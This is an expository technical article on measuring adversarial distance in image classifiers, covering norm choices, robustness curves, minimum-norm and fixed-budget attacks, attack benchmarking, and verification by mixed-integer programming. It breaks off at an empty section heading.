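# Adversarial distances in image classifiers and the accuracy cost of adversarial training

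## Adversarial distance and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training on pictures with known labels sets a network's many internal numbers, called weights. The network receives a picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The network then computes a score for each label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest score.

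An adversarial example is a picture that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them as ostriches. Random noise does much less harm. On one small network for handwritten digits, their deliberate changes averaged about 0.065 per pixel and caused an error on every image, while random noise of 0.3 per pixel caused errors on about 4%. Averaging over random changes can therefore miss the few kinds of change that make a network fail.

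The adversarial distance measures the worst case instead. It is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Some training methods enlarge it, usually at a price: the network then makes more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered pictures. Written out, the distance of an image x with correct label y is

d(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ such that the classifier's label for x + δ is not y, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

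Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and the box constraint is the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, since a pixel cannot be darker than black. If the classifier already mislabels x, no change is needed and the distance is 0. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) counts a tie for the highest score as a change of label. Without a convention like this, an attacker could get ever closer to the minimum distance without reaching it.

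### What counts as a small change

Everything now depends on how one measures size. Four measures are in common use, and each describes a different sort of tampering:

- ℓ0 counts how many values change, however much each one changes. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count alone.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
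- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A small ℓ∞ change can alter every pixel slightly, while a small ℓ0 change alters only a few pixels but can give them any colour. ℓ1 and ℓ2 fall in between, with ℓ1 closer to ℓ0 because the smallest successful ℓ1 changes tend to be concentrated in a few pixels. But an ℓ1 attack doesn't have to be concentrated, because the limit fixes only the total change and the attacker can choose how to spread it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network. In every one, a cap of 32/255 or tighter on the change to any single value preserved at least 95% of the attack's success rate.

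In a colour image, ℓ0 can count either pixels or individual channel values, and the two counts differ by up to a factor of three. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on proving that attacks on a few pixels fail, counts pixels, so three pixels cover nine input values. Shirian and colleagues instead count each channel of each pixel separately. If an attacker must change at least two pixels to fool a classifier, the minimum number of channel values is between two and six. A few-pixel attack may change up to k pixels to any allowed values, so its budget k counts pixels.

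### A classifier with two pixels

A linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, gives a simple example of how the four measures behave. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture with two greyscale pixels, x₁ and x₂, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. It labels the picture "light" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. When both pixels are white, x = (1, 1) and the score is 5, so an attacker has to lower the score by 5 to change the label.

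| Measure | Adversarial distance | A smallest change | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−5/7, −5/7) | (2/7, 2/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | (−1/3, −1) | (2/3, 0) |
| ℓ0 | 2 pixels | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Each of these distances is the required fall in the score, 5, divided by the most the score can fall per unit of change. Under ℓ∞, one unit lets the attacker lower both pixels by 1, which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. Under ℓ1, the attacker does best to put the whole unit on x₂, where the weight is larger, for a fall of 4. Under ℓ2, the attacker does best to lower the pixels in proportion to their weights, for a fall of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distances are therefore 5/7, 5/4 and 1.

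That rate is the dual norm of the weights, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of size at most 1. The general rule for a linear score w·x + b, with no box constraint, is

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that measures the change. So ℓ2 pairs with itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ pair with each other. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove the rule in two steps. Hölder's inequality bounds |w·δ| by ‖δ‖_p times ‖w‖_q, so no smaller change can do the job, and they then write down a change that achieves the bound exactly. With more than two labels, as Hein and Andriushchenko show, one applies the same division to each wrong label in turn, using the gap between the two scores and the difference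 between the two sets of weights, and keeps the smallest result.

The rule gives 5/4 for ℓ1, but the table has 4/3 because of the box. Lowering the score by 5 through x₂ alone would require x₂ = −0.25, and a pixel can't be darker than 0. The attacker can therefore lower the score by only 4 through x₂ and must get the last 1 from x₁ at the worse rate of 3 per unit, which adds 1/3 to the distance. The box has a larger effect in ℓ0, where it raises the distance from 1 to 2. Blacking out x₂ leaves a score of 1 and blacking out x₁ leaves a score of 2, so the attacker must change both pixels. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions already lie inside the box, so they stay the same. Because the box only removes options, it can raise a distance but never lower one.

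Distances in different norms are not directly comparable. The ℓ∞ size of any change is at most its ℓ2 size, which is at most its ℓ1 size, so the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances of 5/7, 1 and 4/3 for one classifier and one picture must come in that order. For a linear classifier without a box constraint, changing the norm rescales every distance by the same factor. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, show that this no longer holds when the boundary between labels is curved. They construct sets of points that all have ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabola but widely different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. Neural networks have curved or many-sided boundaries, so the norm can affect which images are fragile.

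### Datasets and usual budgets

Most of the research uses three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship", and ImageNet contains full-size photographs, typically in 1,000 classes. For each dataset, researchers tend to fix a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The budgets below for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the reference values in Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, and those for MNIST come from Risse and colleagues.

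| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | ℓ1 budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | varies | varies | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

The fractions have a denominator of 255 because an 8-bit colour channel has 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a change of eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. An ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 is enough to change twelve channel values from 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values in an image by about one level each. These budgets are customary, but Shirian and colleagues used ℓ1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet for their main results.

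Each of the two budgets in a row also allows changes that the other forbids. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget permits, gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker move a single value by 0.5, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

Risse and colleagues found no stated reason for the customary perturbation budgets, so they checked them against the data. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two from different classes are 0.27 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The image halfway between them is within 0.135 of both but can receive only one label, so at a budget of 0.135 every classifier must fail on at least one of the two. The customary budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is below that limit. For MNIST, the closest pair are 0.88 apart, so the limit is 0.44, which is above a budget of 0.3.

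Greater adversarial distance came with lower accuracy in some of the first measurements, which Szegedy and colleagues made on MNIST. They reported root-mean-square changes per pixel, and multiplying these by √784 = 28 gives ℓ2 distances. Their linear classifier with the lightest penalty on large weights had an average distance of about 1.7 and mislabelled 7.4% of test images. With the heaviest penalty, the average distance rose to about 3.9 and the test error to 20%.

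### From distances to the robustness curve

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share that it still labels correctly under every change within ε. An image counts toward robust accuracy exactly when its adversarial distance is greater than ε.

Suppose a test set has five images with ℓ2 distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.5. The classifier mislabels the first image without an attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 0.2, the attacker can also make it mislabel the second image, and robust accuracy is 60%. At 0.4 it is 20%, and at 1.5 it is zero. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget and steps down each time the budget reaches another image's distance. Robust accuracy at ε is 1 − F(ε), where F(ε), the cumulative distribution of the distances, is the share of images whose distance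 is at most ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy rather than 100% because images that the classifier already mislabels have distance 0.

Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the curve, plotted error instead of accuracy, which flips the curve vertically. They also defined a margin curve, which is based only on whether the label changes, regardless of whether the original label was correct. How misclassified images are treated also affects the mean distance, which in the example is 0.5 over all five images but 0.625 over the four that the classifier gets right.

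The area under the curve equals the mean distance. For the five images, the area is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.5, and the distances sum to 2.5, so their mean is also 0.5. The two are always equal because each image adds one fifth to the height of the curve until the budget reaches its distance. Each image therefore contributes a strip whose area is one fifth of its distance, and the strips add up to the mean. Mathematicians call this the layer-cake representation, and *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) gives a short proof of it for a threshold curve from another field.

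The mean is often not a good summary. In the example, one very robust image supplies 60% of the area. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticizes a similar average and calls for measures that weigh robustness more uniformly.

Comparing classifiers at a single attack budget can mislead because their robust accuracy curves can cross. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attack. At a budget of 1/255, a network from adversarial training (training on images altered to raise the model's loss) kept 62% robust accuracy, against 57% for a network trained on a provable bound on its loss. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 8% and the other kept 27%. The choice of budget can therefore determine which network looks more robust, yet 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed reported only one budget.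 In a 2026 comparison of stronger models, Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 budget varied.

Two networks may differ on individual images even where their robust accuracy curves meet. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, give the example of two networks with similar robust accuracy at ε. Many images have adversarial distances barely above ε in one network, but well above it in the other.

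### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers can calculate the adversarial distance exactly for a linear classifier. The minimisation that defines this distance is generally intractable for a neural network, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance. In the two-pixel example, blacking out the picture is an ℓ2 change of √2 ≈ 1.41 and produces the label "dark", so the distance is at most 1.41. The attack doesn't show whether a smaller change would work, though in this example one does. A failed attack shows even less, because there may be no adversarial example within the budget or the search may have been poor.

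A lower bound on the adversarial distance requires a proof. In the same example, the score can fall by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 change, so no change smaller than 1 can bring it from 5 to 0. Hein and Andriushchenko extended this argument to classifiers with smooth scores. They divide the gap between two scores by the steepest slope that the gap can have anywhere in a region around the image. The gap may be that steep only far from the image, so the lower bound is usually smaller than the true distance.

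A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. The critical ε of an image is the largest budget at which the image is provably still classified correctly. Bosman and colleagues note that, in theory, critical ε and adversarial distance differ by a negligible amount. In practice, the verifier tests a finite list of budgets and sometimes runs out of time or memory, which leaves a verification gap between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest budget at which an attack is known to succeed.

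Distances found by attacks can only be too long, so they produce a robustness curve on or above the true one. A robust accuracy of 60% under attack therefore means that the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. Proved distances produce a curve on or below the true one because they can only be too short. Mean distances are bounded in the same way. Scionis and colleagues compute the area under a curve of attack distances, which is at least the true mean, provided it covers the curve until accuracy reaches zero. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) defines the average certified radius as the mean of proved distances, with mislabelled images counted as 0. This average is at most the true mean.

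## Finding the distance with attacks

Most attacks rely on the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each pixel value changes. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the scores with one forward pass through the network and the gradient with one backward pass. Researchers measure how much computation an attack uses by counting these passes, each of which they call a query.

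A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, can't solve this problem directly. *AttackBench*, a comparison of attacks by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), explains that the requirement that the label be wrong is not differentiable. The label stays constant until it flips, so there is no slope to follow. Attacks can instead use the margin m(x), the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the wrong labels, which is positive while the label is right and negative once it is wrong.

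### DeepFool: one linear approximation after another

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as a linear classifier over and over again. At the current picture, the attack replaces each score with its tangent, a linear function with the same value and slope. It then finds the nearest boundary of that linear classifier with the division rule from the previous section, moves there, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. With two labels and ℓ2 distance, each step is

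−m(x) ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂²,

where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin. With more labels, the attack steps towards the closest wrong one. For other norms it uses the matching dual norm, so an ℓ∞ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. At the end, the attack multiplies the whole change by 1.02 to push the picture just past the boundary.

On a linear classifier without a box constraint, DeepFool's first step is the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary is curved, DeepFool may need several steps and may miss the nearest point. Suppose a two-pixel picture gets the score x₁² + 4x₂² − 1 and the label "light" if the score is positive. At the white picture (1, 1) the score is 4 and the gradient is (2, 8), so the first step has length 4/√68 ≈ 0.49 and leads to (0.88, 0.53). The score there is still 0.90 because the slope decreases along the way. Three more steps bring the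 picture almost exactly to the boundary, at (0.785, 0.310), with a total ℓ2 change of 0.723. The nearest boundary point, (0.693, 0.361), is only 0.709 away, but DeepFool stops once it has crossed the boundary and doesn't search along it for a closer point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. But on a small MNIST network it took 110 milliseconds per image, while the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds and found slightly larger changes.

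### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their ℓ2 attack combines the size of the change and the margin into one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0).

The first term favours small changes, and the second penalises changes that leave the label correct. Once the label flips, the second term is zero and the search only has to shrink the change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the benefit of the margin over the cross-entropy loss that Szegedy and colleagues used. The attack satisfies the box constraint by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w.

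The constant c is hard to choose. The linear two-pixel classifier from the previous section has a score that starts at 5 and falls by 5 per unit of ℓ2 change in the best direction. For a change of size t in that direction, the attack's objective is t² + c(5 − 5t) until the label flips at t = 1. This objective is lowest at t = 2.5c, so if c is below 0.4, the search stops before it reaches the boundary. For a general linear score with distance d and slope g, the threshold for c is 2d/g. An image far from the boundary on a gentle slope therefore needs a large constant, but the attacker doesn't know d or the slope along the way in advance.

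The attack therefore runs a separate search over c for each image, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. If c is set very high to avoid the search, the second term dominates and the attack ends with a larger change than necessary. The usual settings try nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each. EAD, a later attack, uses the same kind of penalty for ℓ1 and has the same tuning problem.

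### DDN and FMN: a radius that shrinks and grows

Rony and colleagues avoid the constant altogether. Their attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), keeps a radius that sets the ℓ2 size of the change, and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. The radius starts at 1, and each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, rescale it to a chosen step length, and add it to the current change.
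2. Multiply the radius by 0.95 if the current picture is already mislabelled, and by 1.05 if it is not.
3. Rescale the change so that its length equals the radius, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack returns the smallest successful change it found. Near the boundary, the radius alternately grows and shrinks. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, which makes the search finer.

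On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN gave a mean distance within 5% of the one found by the full Carlini–Wagner search, which needed about 54,000 gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 300 steps of DDN took half an hour and gave a mean distance of 0.37. The Carlini–Wagner search took 35 hours and gave 0.47, which is further from the minimum distance.

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. Until FMN finds a first adversarial example, it sets the radius to

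ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q,

which is the size of the change so far plus the linear estimate of the distance still to go. After the first success, it shrinks the radius while the picture is mislabelled and enlarges it slightly whenever the correct label returns. These adjustments get smaller over time, so the search settles near the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a version with automatic tuning, starts with an unlimited radius so that the first steps can explore freely.

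FMN also differs from DDN in how it enforces the radius. DDN rescales every change to exactly that length, which Pintor and colleagues argue hinders the search in norms other than ℓ2. FMN leaves a change alone if it is already within the radius and otherwise projects it to the closest allowed change. In ℓ∞, the projection caps the size of each value's change at ε. In ℓ2, it scales the whole change down. In ℓ1, it shrinks every value's change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, which tends to leave only some of the pixels altered.

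### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack starts from a set ε and looks for any successful change within it. The best-known example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the update

x ← P(x + η∇L(x)),

where L is the loss, η is the step size and P projects the picture back into the allowed region. In ℓ∞, PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so every value moves by the same amount before the projection. The starting point is either the original image or a random point within the budget.

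PGD is designed to maximize the loss, not to keep the change smaller than ε, so a successful run shows only that the distance is at most ε. Measuring the distance requires repeating the attack at several budgets. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 for ℓ∞ and double the budget until the attack succeeds, or halve it until the attack fails. They then bisect the remaining interval, for ten runs in total. If an image's true distance is 5.3/255 and the attack succeeds whenever the budget allows it, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, and the remaining six runs bring the estimate to 5.3125/255. But if the attack wrongly fails at 6/255, the bisection tests only larger budgets from then on.

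Some researchers instead use a fixed grid of budgets. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, run 20 steps of PGD at each budget from 1/255 to 8/255, always starting from the unaltered image. They attack training images that they deliberately mislabelled, to see how small a change restores the original label. This grid can't separate two images whose distances fall between the same two budgets, or measure a distance above 8/255.

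AutoAttack is the standard fixed-budget test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, after finding that PGD often fails because of a badly chosen step size or loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

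- APGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with a loss based on ratios of logits, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that follows linear estimates of the boundary, also aimed at nine labels;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 networks. AutoAttack can still overestimate a defence's robustness. The RobustBench leaderboard lists AutoAttack's result next to the best known robust accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

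A minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve in one run, because you can compare the distances it finds with any budget afterwards. It can also be at least as strong as a fixed-budget attack at a particular budget. With 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, Pintor and colleagues fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on 65.8% of images with FMN, a minimum-norm attack, and on 61.7% with PGD, a fixed-budget attack.

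### How a poor search distorts the distribution

An attack can overestimate an adversarial distance but never underestimate it. In practice, the size of the error varies between images and between networks, which can change the shape of the measured robustness curve and the order of the images by distance. If every estimate were too long by the same factor, the error would only stretch the curve.

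Weak gradients are one cause. The cross-entropy loss depends on probabilities computed from the network's logits. If the correct logit is 110 above all the others, each wrong label has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found nearly this situation in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every label and every true distance unchanged. Their logit-ratio loss avoids the problem by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

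Stopping too early has a similar effect. When Rony and colleagues cut the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet to four values of c with 25 steps each, the mean distance rose from 0.47 to 1.58. The attack still succeeded on every image, so the problem could not be detected from its success rate.

The choice of attack can also distort comparisons between networks. Rony and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, and recorded the smallest change any of the three found for each image. The table shows the median ℓ2 distances.

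| Network | DeepFool alone | Smallest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.29 | 1.39 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 5.29 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 0.58 |

When measured with DeepFool alone, the adversarially trained network's median distance is 2.3 times the ordinary network's on both datasets. With all three attacks, the ratio is 1.3 on MNIST and 4.8 on CIFAR-10. A weak attack can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a defence or hide most of it.

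A search from a single starting point can settle at a place on the boundary where every small move along it increases the distance, and so miss a closer place elsewhere. Restarting from random points helps, as do targeted runs, which push the image towards one chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner attack every wrong label and keep the easiest. Extra starts use more queries, so under a fixed limit each search gets fewer.

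Finally, an attack may fail to find an adversarial example for some images. Averaging only the successes leaves out these images, which may be especially robust, so the reported mean can be too low even though none of the individual distances is. Pintor and colleagues instead report the median and count each failure as an infinite distance, so the reported median remains an upper bound on the true one.

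### Scoring attacks against a pool

Since nobody knows the true distances in large networks, Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the best result from a pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues build on their score, which they call the Attack Optimality Index. For each image x, they take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found:

d\*(x) = the minimum of d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool.

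These distances give a robustness curve called the attack frontier. Let ε_min be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and let A_a and A\* be the areas up to ε_min under the curve of attack a and under the frontier. With clean accuracy ρ(0), the index is

AOI(a) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A_a) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A\*).

An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within ε_min, because its curve then stays flat at clean accuracy.

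Suppose the pool's distances for the five images from the previous section are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.5. Clean accuracy is 0.8, ε_min is 1.5 and the area under the frontier is 0.5. If an attack finds 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5, its area is 0.56 and its index is (1.2 − 0.56)/(1.2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.91. If the last distance is 5 instead of 1.5 for both the pool and the attack, the attack makes the same errors but its index rises to 0.98. A single very robust image can therefore make an attack look nearly perfect even though it overestimates the distances of some of the other images by half.

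Cinà and colleagues used this score to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. They also compared a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image. The table shows the best implementation on CIFAR-10 and one of the worst, with scores averaged over the five networks.

| Norm | Best | Score | Among the worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
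| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD, ART library | 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | BIM, ART library | 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | BB, Foolbox library | 32.0% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty during the search, and BIM is an early form of PGD. BB starts from an image the network already mislabels and moves along the boundary. DeepFool scored at most about 41% in ℓ2 and 47% in ℓ∞. APGD did well even though Croce and Hein designed it for fixed budgets, so repeating a good fixed-budget attack is a workable way to measure distances.

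The same attack can also perform very differently between implementations. In ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version but only about 26% in the ART library. ART starts the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the queries before the search reached small budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, against 95.9% and 97% for a version in another library, AdvLib, which uses the logit-ratio loss by default. Reproducing a measured distance therefore requires knowing the attack's version, loss and number of starts as well as its name.

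### Building an ensemble: *Adversarial Frontiers*

No single attack in AttackBench reached the frontier in any norm. Scionis and colleagues therefore combine several attacks and study how best to divide a limited number of queries among them. Their pool for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ includes FMN, PDPGD, DDN and a new attack, APGD-min. For ℓ0 they add a specialised attack, σ-zero. They run each attack untargeted and against the nine most likely wrong labels, and they also run most of the attacks from five random starts.

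APGD-min turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack. It estimates the first radius from the margin and the gradient, as FMN does, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At APGD's checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example so far.

In ℓ1, APGD-min also enforces the radius and the pixel range in a single projection. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) note in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that plain APGD ignores the range and clips afterwards, which can make an attack fail. For example, on the linear two-pixel classifier with an ℓ1 budget of 4/3, an attack that ignores the range uses the whole budget on x₂ and lowers it to −1/3. Clipping raises x₂ back to 0, the score is then 1, and the attack fails. Changing x₂ by 1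 and x₁ by the remaining 1/3 would have succeeded.

The division of queries follows a greedy rule. It starts with no queries for any attack and considers raising each run to 100, 200 or any further multiple of 100 up to 1,000. For every option, it computes

(increase in the average index) / (number of added queries)

and picks the highest value, then repeats until the total runs out or nothing improves the index. A random restart can receive queries only if the attack's basic run has some, and a less likely wrong label can't receive more than a likelier one. Stopping at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries gives three ensembles, each of which extends the smaller one. The rule doesn't guarantee the best possible division, since there are far too many combinations to check.

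In the largest ensembles, random restarts received most of the queries in two of the norms, with 9,300 of 12,000 in ℓ1 and 8,700 in ℓ∞. This fits the earlier point about single starting points, since after a basic run, a fresh start often improved the estimate more than further steps would have.

Scionis and colleagues tested the method on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 of the models to decide how to divide the queries and held out the other 13. The average index on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the division carried over to new models. The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models.

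| Norm | Average index, 4,000 → 12,000 queries | Index at least equal to AutoAttack's, at 12,000 | At least as strong at the usual budget, at 12,000 | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% → 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% → 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3% → 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

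The ensemble is clearly stronger than AutoAttack in ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, it lowered robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack (lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack). In ℓ∞ the two are about equal, with AutoAttack slightly ahead at the budget where it is normally used.

Comparing the indices is less direct than comparing results at one budget. AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve lies below such a line, the line overstates the area under the curve and lowers AutoAttack's index. In ℓ∞ the two indices differ by less than one point on every held-out model, so this could affect some of the ten wins. It matters less in ℓ2, where the results at the usual budget agree with the index comparison.

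Query counts are also hard to compare, because AutoAttack tests one budget while the ensemble's 12,000 queries give the whole curve. AutoAttack needs more queries when more images resist it. In ℓ∞ it used 192 on a model whose accuracy fell to zero and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. For a single ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack therefore needs fewer queries than the ensemble and is about as strong. Scionis and colleagues also use their ensembles to rank defences.

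The index compares an attack only with the rest of the pool, so a score near 1 doesn't show that the attack found the true minimum. If every true distance were half of what the pool found, the scores would stay the same. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so they may all miss the same smaller changes. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Adding different attacks can lower the frontier, but only a proof that no smaller change works can establish that a distance is minimal.

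## Proving the distance with verifiers

A verifier checks whether any picture within a budget ε of x gets a wrong label. It tries either to find such a picture, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, or to prove that none exists. Repeating the check at other budgets tightens the upper and lower bounds on the adversarial distance.

Most of this research uses the ℓ∞ norm, where each pixel value can vary within its own interval, so the allowed images form a box. Budgets below are in ℓ∞ unless another norm is named. Budgets that limit how many pixels can change don't form a box and need other methods.

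### Turning a network into constraints

Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of earlier values and outputs z if z is positive (the active state) or 0 otherwise (the inactive state). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and its lowest margin is easy to compute. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so checking each one is feasible only for tiny networks.

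Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave the choice of states to a solver. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's output y gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

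y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and when a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, so the encoding is exact. Adding the box constraint and requiring some wrong label to score at least as high as the right one gives a program whose solutions are precisely the adversarial examples within the budget.

### Bounds and branching

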